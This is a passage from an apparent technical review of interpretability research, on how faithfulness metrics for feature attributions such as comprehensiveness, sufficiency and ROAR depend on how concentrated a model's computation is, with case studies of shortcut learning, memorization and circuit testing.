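Edin and colleagues also built two models in which the features' effects do not simply add up. The OR model gives 0.7 points if feature 1 or feature 2 is present and 0.3 points if feature 3 or feature 4 is. The AND model gives the same points but requires both features of each pair. Neither model has an obvious correct attribution, so they tried every possible ranking of the features and kept the best scores. These were 0.6 on comprehensiveness and 0.325 on sufficiency (where lower is better) for the OR model, and 0.925 and 0.65 for the AND model. Redundancy between features therefore worsens a model's comprehensiveness score and improves its sufficiency score, while mutual dependence does the reverse.

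The four features have the same Shapley values in both models: 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15, with a Gini coefficient of 0.2. Ranking the features by these values gives a comprehensiveness of 0.6 and a sufficiency of 0.4 in the OR model, and 0.85 and 0.65 in the AND model. The gap between the two scores is 0.2 in both models, equal to the Gini coefficient. This equality holds whenever features interact only in pairs, the tester ranks them by Shapley value, and none of the values is negative. The interactions move both scores in the same direction, up if they are positive and down if they are negative, because an interaction term disappears when either feature in the pair is removed.

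The four toy rules over five cues involve larger interactions. In the scores below, "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, and all five cues are present at the start.

| Rule | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency score |
|---|---|---|
| One-cue | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| All-cues | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Majority | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Any-cue | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The scores shown for the one-cue rule are for the correct ranking, which puts the decisive cue first. The other three rules get the same score under every ranking because their cues are interchangeable. The one-cue rule has the best value in both columns. The all-cues rule matches it on comprehensiveness and the any-cue rule matches it on sufficiency, but the majority rule, which is the closest to holistic judgment, scores worse on both.

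The majority rule scored zero under single removals, but it gets some credit when words are removed one after another until none are left. Its verdict flips at the third removal, so the falls in output are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1. They average 0.6, the same as for five cues that each add a fifth of the output. A one-cue rule still scores higher.

### Different limits for trained models

Edin and colleagues found the upper limits of about 0.3 and 0.8 by testing two trained text classifiers on 339 Yelp reviews of at most 12 words. The limit was about 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews and about 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp reviews.

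These limits do not isolate the effect of concentration, because the two models also differ in architecture and training data, and possibly in what they output when no words are left. If a model still gives 60% to "positive" for a completely masked review, its probability can fall by at most 40 percentage points by the end of the test, however it combines the words.

Edin and colleagues' remedy is to place each score between the lowest and the highest that any ranking could get for that model and input:

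normalized AOPC = (AOPC − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit).

This is the version in the paper's algorithm. The equation in Edin and colleagues' text subtracts the upper limit in the numerator. That would put every score between −1 and 0, and it appears to be a mistake.

Finding the exact limits means checking every ranking, which is impractical for long texts. The approximate method builds rankings one word at a time and keeps only the most promising few at each step. Keeping five was enough for most datasets, and at that setting a 512-token input (a token is a word or part of one) took about ten minutes. AG-News, a set of news articles sorted by topic, required keeping 1,000, perhaps because several words had to be removed together before the prediction changed.

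Edin and colleagues then compared twelve models and eight attribution methods on five datasets, using Kendall's coefficient to measure how much normalization changed the rankings. The coefficient is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. When models were ranked by comprehensiveness, it ranged from 0.25 on AG-News to 0.93 on IMDB film reviews. For sufficiency, it ranged from 0.43 on SST-2, another set of film reviews, to 1.0 on SNLI. The rankings of attribution methods changed less, with coefficients from 0.81 to 0.99. Raw scores therefore distort comparisons between models by anything from not at all to enough to make the ranking nearly useless.

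For additive models, normalization makes a correct explanation's score independent of concentration. The best ranking gets 1 on comprehensiveness and 0 on sufficiency, whatever the Gini coefficient G. But normalizing divides by the distance between the limits, which equals G, so it magnifies small mistakes when G is small.

For example, suppose five words contribute 22, 21, 20, 19 and 18% of an output, and an explanation lists the same five numbers in reverse order. No attribution is off by more than 4 percentage points, but the normalized comprehensiveness is 0, the worst possible score. Now suppose the contributions are 70, 9, 8, 7 and 6%, and the explanation gets the first right but reverses the other four. The errors are similar in size, but the score is 0.96. Even after normalization, then, the metric is biased against distributed models whenever attributions are slightly inaccurate,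 as they usually are.

At the extreme, every ranking scores the same and the formula divides zero by zero, as happens with the all-cues, majority and any-cue rules. An explanation that correctly lists five equal cues therefore gets no score, though one can reasonably say there is nothing to score, because no ranking of interchangeable cues is better than another.

Some differences between trained models survive normalization. With DecompX, the best-performing attribution method, comprehensiveness on the longer Yelp reviews was 0.75 for BERT and 0.44 for RoBERTa, this time with both models trained on film reviews. Edin and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa's computation fits poorly with the assumptions of attribution methods, such as independence between features. If they are right, RoBERTa scores lower because its explanations are less accurate. Other models that combine evidence in complicated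 ways would score lower for the same reason, and the metric should not be corrected to remove that difference.

### Comparisons within one model

The main objection to this argument is that these metrics work well for comparing explanations of a single model. In an additive model, removing the i largest contributions lowers the output at least as much as removing any other i. The correct ranking therefore scores at least as well as any other, whether or not the model is concentrated. The same holds if the model converts its total into a confidence or a verdict, as long as a higher total never lowers the output. On this view, the bias only affects comparisons between models, and researchers can avoid such comparisons or normalize the scores.

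The stable rankings of attribution methods in Edin and colleagues' experiments are weak evidence for the objection. For one model and one input, normalization subtracts a fixed number and divides by another, so it cannot change which of two explanations scores higher. Rankings can change only when scores are averaged over many inputs. Their stability therefore follows largely from arithmetic and does little to show that the original ranking was right.

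The objection also depends on the features' contributions adding up. In the AND model, ranking by Shapley value puts features 1 and 2 first and scores 0.85. A ranking that starts with features 1 and 3 scores 0.925, although feature 3 has a Shapley value of 0.15 and feature 2 has one of 0.35. Removing feature 1 already eliminates the first pair's contribution, so removing feature 2 next has no further effect. In the OR model, the Shapley ranking achieves the best comprehensiveness but scores 0.40 on sufficiency, where lower is better. A ranking that puts one of the two most valuable features last scores 0.325, because that feature is redundant while the other one in its pair is present.

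So within a single model, the metrics can give a higher score to a ranking that lists one member of each interacting group than to a ranking that lists everything the model relies on. This matters because researchers can search for high scores directly. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) tests several such search methods on six text classification datasets. The best method beat the next best by up to 17 points on comprehensiveness. In an AND model, a search like this would select the ranking that places feature 2 below feature 3.

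When features interact, no list of one number per feature, including Shapley values, is correct for every removal. You, Qu and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this in *Sum-of-Parts*. They take the all-cues rule, a product of d features that are each 0 or 1, and assign each feature a number. The numbers for a set of features should add up to the effect of deleting that set. The researchers then total the errors over all possible sets.

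The problem can arise with only two features. Suppose deleting either one, or both, lowers the output by 1. If each feature gets a score of 1, the predicted drop from deleting both is 2, which is off by 1. If each gets a score of 1/2, the prediction for deleting both is correct, but the prediction for each single deletion is off by 1/2. The total error is 1 in both cases, and no other pair of scores makes it smaller.

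For larger products, You and colleagues prove that linear programming, a standard optimization technique, yields a lower bound on this total. They prove a similar bound for insertion, which adds features to an empty input, using a sum of two overlapping products. For a single product, giving every feature a score of 0 keeps the total insertion error to at most 1, because those scores are wrong only for the full set.

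They also state that the unavoidable errors grow exponentially with the number of features, but this is a conjecture based on curves fitted to calculations with 2 to 20 features. The growth is also less serious than it sounds, because the error is a total over all sets of features, and the number of sets doubles with each added feature. For a product of 20 features, the fitted deletion error is about 185,000 over roughly a million sets, or about 0.18 per set, when the true effect of each deletion is 1. The fitted error grows slightly more slowly than the number of sets, so the average error per set falls as features are added.

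These theorems mean that we cannot assume every model has a correct per-feature explanation for a test to find. Unlike the AND model, they do not show that a test will pick the wrong explanation. They concern the size of attributions, while comprehensiveness and sufficiency use only their order.

Edin and colleagues make a related point about sensitivity-n, a metric that requires the attributions of a set of features to add up to the effect of removing that set. If the output needs only one of two features, removing either one alone has no effect, so both attributions must be 0. But removing both has an effect of 1, so the attributions must also add up to 1, which is impossible.

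Assigning credit to groups of features solves the problem in principle. You et al. prove that a polynomial with m terms needs at most m groups for zero error on both insertion and deletion. The all-cues rule needs a single group of five. The majority rule, written as a polynomial, has 16 terms, with coefficients of +1 for each of the ten groups of three, −3 for each of the five groups of four, and +6 for the group of five. This explanation is exact but far harder to read than "at least three of the five".

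You and colleagues also built classifiers that make a prediction from each of several groups of features and add up the results, so their explanations are correct by construction. They tested them with a deletion score, which measures how quickly the predicted probability drops as the top-scored features are removed. Their method had the best score on ImageNet, a large photograph dataset, but some other methods did better elsewhere. They say the score favors models that use few features, regardless of how faithful they are. They have an obvious interest in discounting a test that their method sometimes lost, but the Gini identity supports their claim. The ImageNet result also shows that a model that combines many parts can still get the best score.

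### Fixed cutoffs

Many researchers remove only a fixed number or share of the words. In an additive model, comprehensiveness at a cutoff of k words is the combined share of the k largest contributions, regardless of the Gini coefficient.

This can reverse a comparison, as it does for the 41-part mechanisms A (60% from one part, 1% from each of the others) and B (10% from each of ten parts). Averaging comprehensiveness as all the parts are removed one by one gives 0.80 for A and 0.89 for B, because B has the higher Gini coefficient. Averaging only over the cutoffs of 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50%, or about 1, 2, 4, 8 and 20 parts, gives 0.66 for A and 0.50 for B. Two common versions of the same metric therefore rank the two models' faithfulness in opposite orders, even though both explanations are correct.

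Using a single cutoff based on how many words people mark also penalizes a model for using more evidence than people point to. If annotators typically mark five words and a model weighs thirty equally, a correct explanation cannot score above one sixth on comprehensiveness.

Cutoffs also make it harder to compare explanations of the same model. In an additive model, no ranking can score higher than the correct one, but any ranking with the same words above the cutoff, in any order, still ties with it. Under the majority rule with five cues present, every explanation scores zero at a cutoff of one or two. In the AND model with a cutoff of two, picking the two features with the highest Shapley values scores 0.7, while picking one feature from each pair scores 1.0.

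Some metrics instead count how many words the tester must remove before the prediction changes. Edin and colleagues expect these metrics to share the problem, since it takes fewer removals to change the prediction of a model that relies on few features. As expected, the count is one for the toy one-cue rule and three for the toy majority rule.

### Soft perturbation

Removing words completely treats all the selected words alike, even if the explanation gives one of them ten times the weight of another. In *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, Zhao and Aletras (2023) propose a softer test. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, and the test randomly sets some of those numbers to zero. If a word has an attribution of 0.3, each of its numbers has a 30% chance of being set to zero under soft comprehensiveness and a 30% chance of being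 kept under soft sufficiency. The test applies this to every word, so it needs no cutoff for selecting words.

The test was how often each metric rated a real attribution as more faithful than random scores. Soft comprehensiveness did so 52.9% of the time, compared with 39.4% for ordinary comprehensiveness. Soft sufficiency did so 46.2% of the time, compared with 34.9% for the ordinary version. This is a clear improvement, but 52.9% is low for a choice between two explanations when one is random.

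Scores still depend on concentration under soft perturbation. Suppose a model is additive, each word's contribution falls in proportion to how many of its numbers are set to zero, and the attributions are the correct shares. A word with share c then loses, on average, a fraction c of its contribution, which lowers the output by c². The expected soft comprehensiveness is the sum of these squared shares. Economists use the same sum, called the Herfindahl index, to measure how much a few firms dominate a market.

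Edin and colleagues' two additive models score 0.30 and 0.54 on this measure, a larger relative gap than the original 0.75 and 0.90. The scores also depend on how the attributions are scaled. Dividing them by the largest, so that the top word always gets 1, brings the scores to 0.75 and 0.77.

Zhao and Aletras normalize their scores by dividing them by the fall in confidence when the tester sets the whole input to zero. This corrects for models that have less confidence to lose, but not for how that loss is distributed among the words, so neither toy model's scores change.

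### Retraining after removal

A model's confidence may drop after a deletion because information is missing or only because the damaged input is unusual. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) separates these causes by retraining. Its method, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), replaces the top-ranked pixels in every training and test image with an average color, trains new models from scratch and measures their accuracy.

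Replacing 90% of the pixels at random cut an image classifier's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.7% to 0.5%. Retraining on images damaged in the same way raised accuracy to 63.5%, so most of the original drop came from the unfamiliar inputs.

Another test used an artificial dataset with 16 features, four of them informative, and a ranking that wrongly put the 12 useless ones on top. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as those features were removed, which made the wrong ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until all 12 were gone.

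But after retraining, the score no longer describes the original model. The film-review model relies on "superb" alone. If a tester deletes "superb" from every review and retrains, the new model can learn from "sharp", "brilliant" and many other words, so accuracy hardly drops and the correct explanation looks wrong. The concentrated model loses its advantage only because the score now depends on how concentrated the information is in the data.

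Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluated model is not the original one, and that accuracy may not drop until every redundant feature is removed. They argue that a drop is still good evidence that the removed features were informative, but that the absence of a drop has more than one explanation.

*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) addresses the redundancy with Recursive ROAR, which computes a new ranking from the retrained model after each round of removal. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", the first round might mask "great". The retrained model then relies on "liked", so the new ranking puts that word first and the next round masks it. On Hooker and colleagues' artificial dataset, this procedure matched the correct order of removal, while ordinary ROAR did not. On a set of medical records with many redundancies,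 one attribution method looked faithful only under the recursive version.

Madsen and colleagues summarize each test as the area between two accuracy curves, one for removing top-ranked words and one for removing random words. They divide this area by the area that would result if accuracy fell immediately to its level with every word masked. This corrects for how much accuracy the model can lose, but an early drop still produces a larger area than a gradual one.

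If a few words carry the information, masking the top-ranked 10% removes it, but if the evidence is spread throughout the text, performance falls slowly even when the ranking is perfect. The results fit this pattern, though the tasks differ in many other ways. For attention weights in an older type of network, scores were 67 to 78% on synthetic puzzles that depend on one to three sentences, 30% on long film reviews and 16% on short ones.

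Both versions of ROAR have other weaknesses. If a tester masks "bad" only in the negative reviews, where it was important, any review that still contains "bad" must be positive, and the retrained model can use the word to predict the label. Madsen and colleagues note that such leaks can make an explanation look less faithful than it is. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in ROAR, so the score also depends on how smooth an attribution map is. Because retraining produces a new model each time, ROAR evaluates a type of model on a task and cannot assess the specific model someone wants to deploy.

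### Inputs unlike the training data

Hase and colleagues also object to inputs that a model never saw in training, but they reject the usual argument against them. For a single trained model, they say, replacing the words is undoubtedly what lowered its confidence. They object instead because the model's response to strange inputs may reflect things it never learned.

In their example, a language model learns to judge the sentiment of single words, and a tester then replaces each word with a mask symbol. Every explanation then depends on the model's output for the mask alone. The mask never appeared in the training data, so that output comes from the random starting values and other settings. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, but these explanations largely don't.

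Their solution, Counterfactual Training, adds a copy of each training example, with the same label but only a random 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the words. Models trained this way lost only 0.7 percentage points of accuracy on average over six datasets and handled missing words much better. Unlike ROAR, the method lets a tester examine individual explanations of the model that will do the task.

Training models to handle deletions better makes the scores more meaningful, but the scores still depend on concentration. The Gini identity already assumes that a missing feature contributes nothing and has no side effects, so the two additive models would still score 0.75 and 0.90 even if models handled every deletion perfectly.

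Counterfactual Training may also change how a model combines evidence. Under the majority rule, a review with only one of its five kinds of praise left gets a "no". In training, that damaged copy would still be labeled "positive", which matches the any-cue rule's answer but not the majority rule's. Training on such copies therefore pushes a model toward answering from whatever fragment remains. That should improve its sufficiency score and could lower its comprehensiveness, because the remaining words can stand in for the deleted ones. A tester who wants to know whether the original model needed most of the evidence would then be examining a model trained to answer with less.

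## Whether shortcuts are concentrated and correct computation is distributed

A score that rises with concentration favors bad models only if their computation tends to be more concentrated than that of good models. Researchers have found concentrated and distributed mechanisms in both good and bad models.

| | Shortcut | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| **Concentrated** | An actor's name decides whether a film review counts as positive | Six or eight neurons out of 1,000 compute a product of three inputs |
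| **Distributed** | Patches all over a photograph each add weak evidence for a class | Hundreds of neurons each add a noisy signal for the right sum |

The entries cover two levels: parts of the input and components inside the model. A mechanism can be concentrated at one level and distributed at the other.

### Planted words, ratings and actor names

Shortcuts are hard to study without knowing which ones a model has learned, so Bastings, Ebert and colleagues planted their own in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021). They took two sets of film reviews and a set of Wikipedia comments labeled toxic or not, and enlarged each by 20% with examples that contained made-up words. In the simplest version, one made-up word always meant label 0 and another always meant label 1. In the others, the label depended on two words appearing together or on their order.

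They then checked that the models had learned the shortcut. On test texts where the planted words determined the label, every model with the shortcut was right at least 99.7% of the time. Models trained on the original data scored 50%, or chance, on the same texts, so nothing else in the texts indicated the label. On ordinary texts, the models with the shortcut lost at most 0.6 percentage points of accuracy on average. The same model can therefore rely on one word in one review and on the ordinary evidence in the next, and a single concentration figure for the whole model may obscure both behaviors.

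These shortcuts were concentrated by design. Bastings and colleagues chose word-level shortcuts partly because they were testing explanation methods that highlight words, which would make a more abstract cue, such as the overlap between two texts, hard to spot. This creates a selection effect, because researchers who look for shortcuts with tools that highlight a few words will mostly find shortcuts of that kind.

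Models learn some concentrated shortcuts that researchers did not plant. Bastings and colleagues cite experiments in which BERT models trained on film reviews largely ignored the text whenever it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". The "3" means little without the "10", so this shortcut is a small version of the all-cues rule, and removing either number should have a large effect.

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) traced a shortcut inside GPT-2. They trained the model on film reviews in which one actor's name appeared only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones. These names occurred in just 0.3% of the training reviews. The model classified 77% of test reviews correctly when they kept their original actors. Swapping in the actor associated with the opposite label lowered accuracy by 33 percentage points. When the names occurred in 1%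 of the training reviews, the model misclassified every test review with a swapped actor.

To find the components responsible, the researchers ran the model on a review with the planted name, replacing the activity of one component at a time with its activity on the same review with a neutral name. One attention head in a late layer had by far the largest direct effect on the label, followed by two others. An early layer attaches information about the label to the name, and the late heads carry that information to the position where the model gives its answer. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so what it computes at the name cannot depend on the words that follow, and in effect it begins computing the label before it has processed the whole review.

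Switching off the late heads reduced the damage done by a misleading name from 30 percentage points to 6, while accuracy on reviews with their original actors changed by less than 1 point. So the shortcut depends heavily on a few components that ordinary classification barely needs. It also involves other components, since the path the researchers traced reproduced only 57% of the misleading name's effect on positive reviews.

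This is good evidence that some shortcuts are concentrated, both in the input and inside the model. Eshuijs and colleagues also expect proper classification to involve all the words, but their circuit analysis covers only the shortcut, so ordinary classification might run through another small group of heads.

### Small sets of pixels

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) searched for the smallest sets of pixels that keep an image classifier confident when everything else is masked. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, fewer than 5% of the 1,024 pixels (about 50) were enough for 99% confidence on average. When four people saw only the most useful 5% of the pixels, they named the right class 19% of the time, compared with about 94% for whole images.

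On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and 1,000 classes, about 9% of the pixels were enough for the classifier to reach 90% confidence. Many of these pixels lay outside the object. In an image of a pizza, they traced the plate and the table, and in an image of a traffic light, they were in the sky.

The CIFAR-10 classifiers were slightly more confident on the best 5% of pixels than on the whole image, so these meaningless pixels would get a sufficiency score below zero, which is excellent.

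However, a small sufficient set does not prove that a model relies on few pixels. Under the any-cue rule, each cue is sufficient alone, yet all five contribute equally. Carter and colleagues found signs of the same redundancy in CIFAR-10, where two search methods found sufficient sets in different parts of the images. The classifiers can answer from a few meaningless pixels, but they may also use the rest when given the whole image.

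For each of three network designs, correctly classified images had larger sufficient sets than misclassified ones, which bears more directly on the premise. The networks were less confident about the images they misclassified, which should have made those sets larger, so confidence cannot explain the difference. Averaging the outputs of several networks also increased both set size and accuracy. Randomly hiding pixels during training and testing enlarged the sets as well. For one design, this lowered accuracy by 1 percentage point on ordinary images and raised it by 5 points on blurred or otherwise corrupted ones.

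In these experiments, better answers were based on more of the image, so a test that keeps only a few pixels would tend to give worse scores to the averaged networks and to correct answers. Carter and colleagues warn against comparing the size of these pixel sets between models, because 99% confidence may not mean the same thing in each. The comparison between correct and incorrect answers within each network is therefore stronger evidence. But a network can also reach a correct answer through a shortcut, so this comparison doesn't directly test whether shortcuts are concentrated.

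### Weak evidence spread over an image

Shortcuts can also be distributed. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduced classifiers called BagNets, which cannot use the layout of an image. A BagNet scores each small patch separately for evidence of each class, then averages the scores. A BagNet using patches of 33 by 33 pixels had the right class among its top five guesses for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs.

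Some of the evidence the BagNets used had little to do with the object. They often identified the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because people tend to hold the fish up for the camera. A BagNet adds up its evidence, so it behaves much like the additive toy models. If the evidence is spread over much of the image, a correct explanation will score low on comprehensiveness, and the metric would penalize a model that deserves suspicion.

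Brendel and Bethge found similar behavior in ordinary networks. VGG-16, a standard image classifier, was 90.1% accurate on normal images and 79.4% accurate on images scrambled into textures, which are much harder for people to classify. Deeper and more accurate networks showed more interaction between distant parts of an image. Masking the patches that mattered most to the BagNets also affected these networks less than VGG-16, which was affected most. So removing a few patches had the largest effect on a network with an especially crude strategy, even though that strategy uses evidence from all over the image.

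For years, researchers described this strategy as a bias toward texture. The best-known evidence came from Geirhos and colleagues, who made hybrid images such as an airplane with the texture of a clock. Networks tended to classify these images by texture, while people tended to use shape. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the texture covered the background as well as the object. Networks of this type add up evidence across the image, so the texture's larger area gave it an advantage.

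Burgert and colleagues instead suppressed one kind of image cue at a time. ResNet50, a standard network, kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture. It kept only 28% when they cut the image into small squares and shuffled them, which destroys local shapes. Under the same shuffling, people kept 76% of their accuracy, and a ResNet50 trained with more modern methods kept 62%.

These networks therefore rely on small shapes more than on texture, and small shapes are not always shortcuts. A beak is part of what makes a flamingo recognizable, but a network that uses fingers to identify a fish is relying on a shortcut. This makes texture a weaker example of a distributed shortcut, but the BagNets still show that a classifier can get most of ImageNet right by adding up local cues, some of them irrelevant.

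The evidence on whether image classifiers rely on backgrounds is mixed. Carter and colleagues found that the pixels sufficient for classifying ImageNet photographs clustered along the borders, while Brendel and Bethge noticed that their BagNets made little use of backgrounds, such as the forest behind a deer.

### Arithmetic from many small rules

Arithmetic in language models is hard to place in the table. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama 3 8B and three other models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama 3 8B, they found neurons that each respond to a simple numerical pattern. For example, one is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to patterns such as an even first number. Each adds a little to the score of 158, and together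 they make it the model's answer.

The model still answered correctly when the researchers kept about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, and replaced the activity of the others with an average. That is 3,200 neurons over 16 layers for each arithmetic operation, and 91% of them matched a recognizable rule. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems that rule applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. The drop was not larger partly because other rules still supported the right answer.

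This mechanism is extremely concentrated by the Gini coefficient. If the 3,200 neurons contributed equally and the others contributed nothing, the coefficient over all the neurons in those layers would be about 0.985, because the 3,200 are a small fraction of the total. But each would contribute only 1/3,200 of the result, so the mechanism would appear distributed in a test that removes only a few neurons, since removing them would have almost no effect.

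It is also debatable whether the mechanism is a shortcut. None of the rules defines subtraction, and the model makes mistakes that a proper algorithm would not. But on the problems it gets right, the rules together narrow the answer to the correct number, as several partial witness descriptions can identify one person. Nikankin and colleagues place the mechanism between an algorithm and memorization.

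### Correct mechanisms with few parts and with many

Some correct mechanisms are very sparse. In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) trained small networks on inputs of 40 numbers, each either 1 or −1. The right answer was the product of the numbers in three fixed positions, which the network had to discover. This task leads to "grokking", in which a network fits its training examples early but handles new examples correctly only after much more training.

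Each network had 1,000 hidden neurons. To see how many mattered, the researchers removed those with the smallest weights for as long as the predictions stayed the same. Before the networks could handle new examples, their predictions depended on a dense subnetwork. Afterwards, in five runs, the predictions depended on 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 neurons. Three numbers that can each be 1 or −1 have eight combinations, so eight neurons are enough to give each combination its own neuron.

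The bad solution was distributed and the correct one was concentrated, which is the opposite of what the premise predicts. Merrill and colleagues attribute the change to a penalty on large weights, which dominates training once the network makes almost no errors on its training examples. The task also favors a sparse solution, because 37 of the 40 inputs are irrelevant.

Practical tasks can have the same structure. Bastings and colleagues point out that a single toxic phrase makes a comment toxic, while a film review's label depends on its dominant sentiment. A model that detects toxic comments correctly may therefore rely on one phrase, just as the diabetes model relied on glucose.

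The best-documented distributed mechanism for computing a correct answer comes from another arithmetic task, addition on a clock face. On a clock with 23 hours numbered from 0, for example, 20 plus 5 is 2. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 512 hidden neurons on this task and worked out how the neurons combine.

Each neuron's weights follow a wave with a single frequency. Each neuron contributes a signal that peaks at the right answer, plus noise that depends on where its wave starts. The neurons cover all 11 possible frequencies, and within each frequency the starting points are spread evenly over the wave's cycle. Most of the noise therefore cancels when the network adds up the contributions. The weights have nearly the same size in every neuron, so no neuron dominates. He and colleagues call this majority voting.

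They also prove what the total looks like in a slightly idealized version of the network. For inputs x and y on a clock with p hours, the score of each candidate answer is proportional to

−1 + p/2 if the candidate is x + y, + p/4 if it is 2x, + p/4 if it is 2y,

with all sums taken around the clock. For 20 plus 5, the right answer, 2, scores 10.5. The numbers 17 and 10, which are twice 20 and twice 5 on this clock, score 4.75 each because some noise remains. Every other number scores −1.

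If all 512 neurons mattered about equally, removing one would reduce the right answer's lead by roughly 0.2%. Removing neurons one at a time would therefore show almost no effect, even though the network's method is fully understood and gives the right answer for every pair of inputs. The proof assumes a simpler response function than the one used in training, but the trained network still got every answer right when the researchers switched it to the simpler function.

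The network is distributed partly because it has more neurons than the task requires. It is also sparse in that each neuron uses only one frequency. When He and colleagues held back some of the data for testing, this network also grokked. The penalty on large weights then removed the extra frequencies within each neuron. Similar training pressure therefore led to a handful of active neurons in one task and hundreds of simplified neurons in the other.

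A less complete example comes from large language models. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) reports that models recall facts through several separate mechanisms. None is sufficient alone, but their contributions add up to the correct answer.

### Memorization and fragility

Memorization is the extreme case of a method that works only on familiar data. One experiment seems to show that networks that memorize are more concentrated than networks that learn the task. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) trained image classifiers on data with some or all of the labels shuffled. A network can fit shuffled labels only by memorizing them. They then switched off more and more units in random order. Networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy faster than networks trained on true labels, although a larger share of shuffled labels did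 not always mean a faster loss.

They also trained 200 networks of the same design on the unaltered CIFAR-10 images, varying only the random starting weights, the order of the training data and the learning rate. The five that did best on new images were more robust to losing units than the five that did worst. In another experiment, with 96 combinations of training settings, the more robust networks also tended to be more accurate on new images (rank correlation 0.91).

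Morcos and colleagues reason that a network that memorizes has to store more information than one that finds a pattern, so it should use more of its capacity and more directions, meaning single units or combinations of units. A unit chosen at random is then more likely to be one that the network needs. By this reasoning, memorization is less concentrated, even though they describe the less robust networks as more reliant on "single directions".

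Suppose someone removes two of the toy rules' five cues at random. The all-cues rule always fails. The one-cue rule fails only if its cue is among the two, which happens 40% of the time. The majority and any-cue rules never fail. Random removal therefore does the most harm to a mechanism that needs every one of its many parts. The experiment measures fragility, which even a fully distributed network can have.

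If memorizing networks are fragile, single removals will have larger effects on them, and a metric that rewards large effects will favor them even if they are no more concentrated. But robustness also depends on training choices. Morcos and colleagues found that batch normalization, a common training technique, made networks more robust. They also tested dropout, which switches off random units during training. Networks that had memorized labels withstood losing about as many units as dropout had removed in training, then deteriorated quickly, so a memorizing network can acquire limited redundancy from its training.

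Later work looked at individual classes and images rather than averages over a whole network. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) switched off single units in networks that classify scenes. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. A network that looks distributed overall can therefore depend heavily on one unit for one class. Beds are a sensible cue for both classes, so the finding adds to the evidence that correct recognition can be concentrated.

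Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, came closer to measuring concentration because they removed the most important neurons first. They mislabeled 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images and trained a network to memorize them. For each image, they removed neurons until the prediction changed. On average, this took 5.1 neurons for mislabeled images and 15.7 for correctly labeled ones.

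Image generators show a similar pattern. *Finding NeMo* (2024) reports that five or fewer neurons were responsible for two thirds of the training images that a model reproduced exactly.

These results are compatible with the expectation that memorizing networks use more directions. If each memorized image depends on a few neurons of its own, thousands of images will together occupy much of the network. For example, if each image needs five particular neurons, switching off a random 10% of neurons leaves all five intact for only 59% of the images, so accuracy falls quickly even though each image's mechanism is small.

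Smaller margins could also explain Maini and colleagues' result. If memorized predictions have smaller margins, removing fewer neurons will change them, as in close cases under the majority rule, even if as many neurons contribute to them as to other predictions. Distinguishing the two explanations requires measuring the margin as well as counting removals.

### Which tasks fit the premise

The premise holds best when the right answer depends on weighing evidence from the whole input, but the data also contain a simple cue that gives it away. Film reviews that include ratings or telltale names are the clearest case. The premise may also hold for memorized images at the level of individual neurons. It fails for tasks with few relevant inputs, such as multiplying three numbers, and is doubtful for toxic comments. It is also unreliable for photographs, where irrelevant cues can be spread as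 widely as relevant ones.

No one knows how often each combination occurs. Researchers choose cases they can analyze, which favors small networks, simple tasks and shortcuts that a few highlighted words can reveal. None of these experiments compared a shortcut with proper classification on the same task using the same measure of concentration.

Bastings and colleagues' method would allow such a comparison, because it produces two models of the same design, only one of which has learned the planted shortcut. A fair test would also need distributed shortcuts, which could be planted by, for instance, making fifty common words slightly more frequent in positive reviews. If models learned these weak cues as readily as they learned a single made-up word, concentration would be a poor guide to whether a model was using a shortcut.

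## Circuits: faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Ablating everything outside a proposed circuit, the usual test of its faithfulness, is the counterpart of the sufficiency test for input words.

### Testing a circuit

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, test circuits with pairs of inputs that need different answers. "The keys on the cabinet" should continue with a plural verb such as "are", while its corrupted partner, "The key on the cabinet", should continue with "is". They run the model on the corrupted input and store the activity of every connection. They then run it on the original input, but use the stored activity for every connection outside the circuit. That activity supports "is", so if the model still gives "are" a higher probability, the circuit carries the information that the task needs.

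They report the result as a share of the full model's performance:

normalized faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′).

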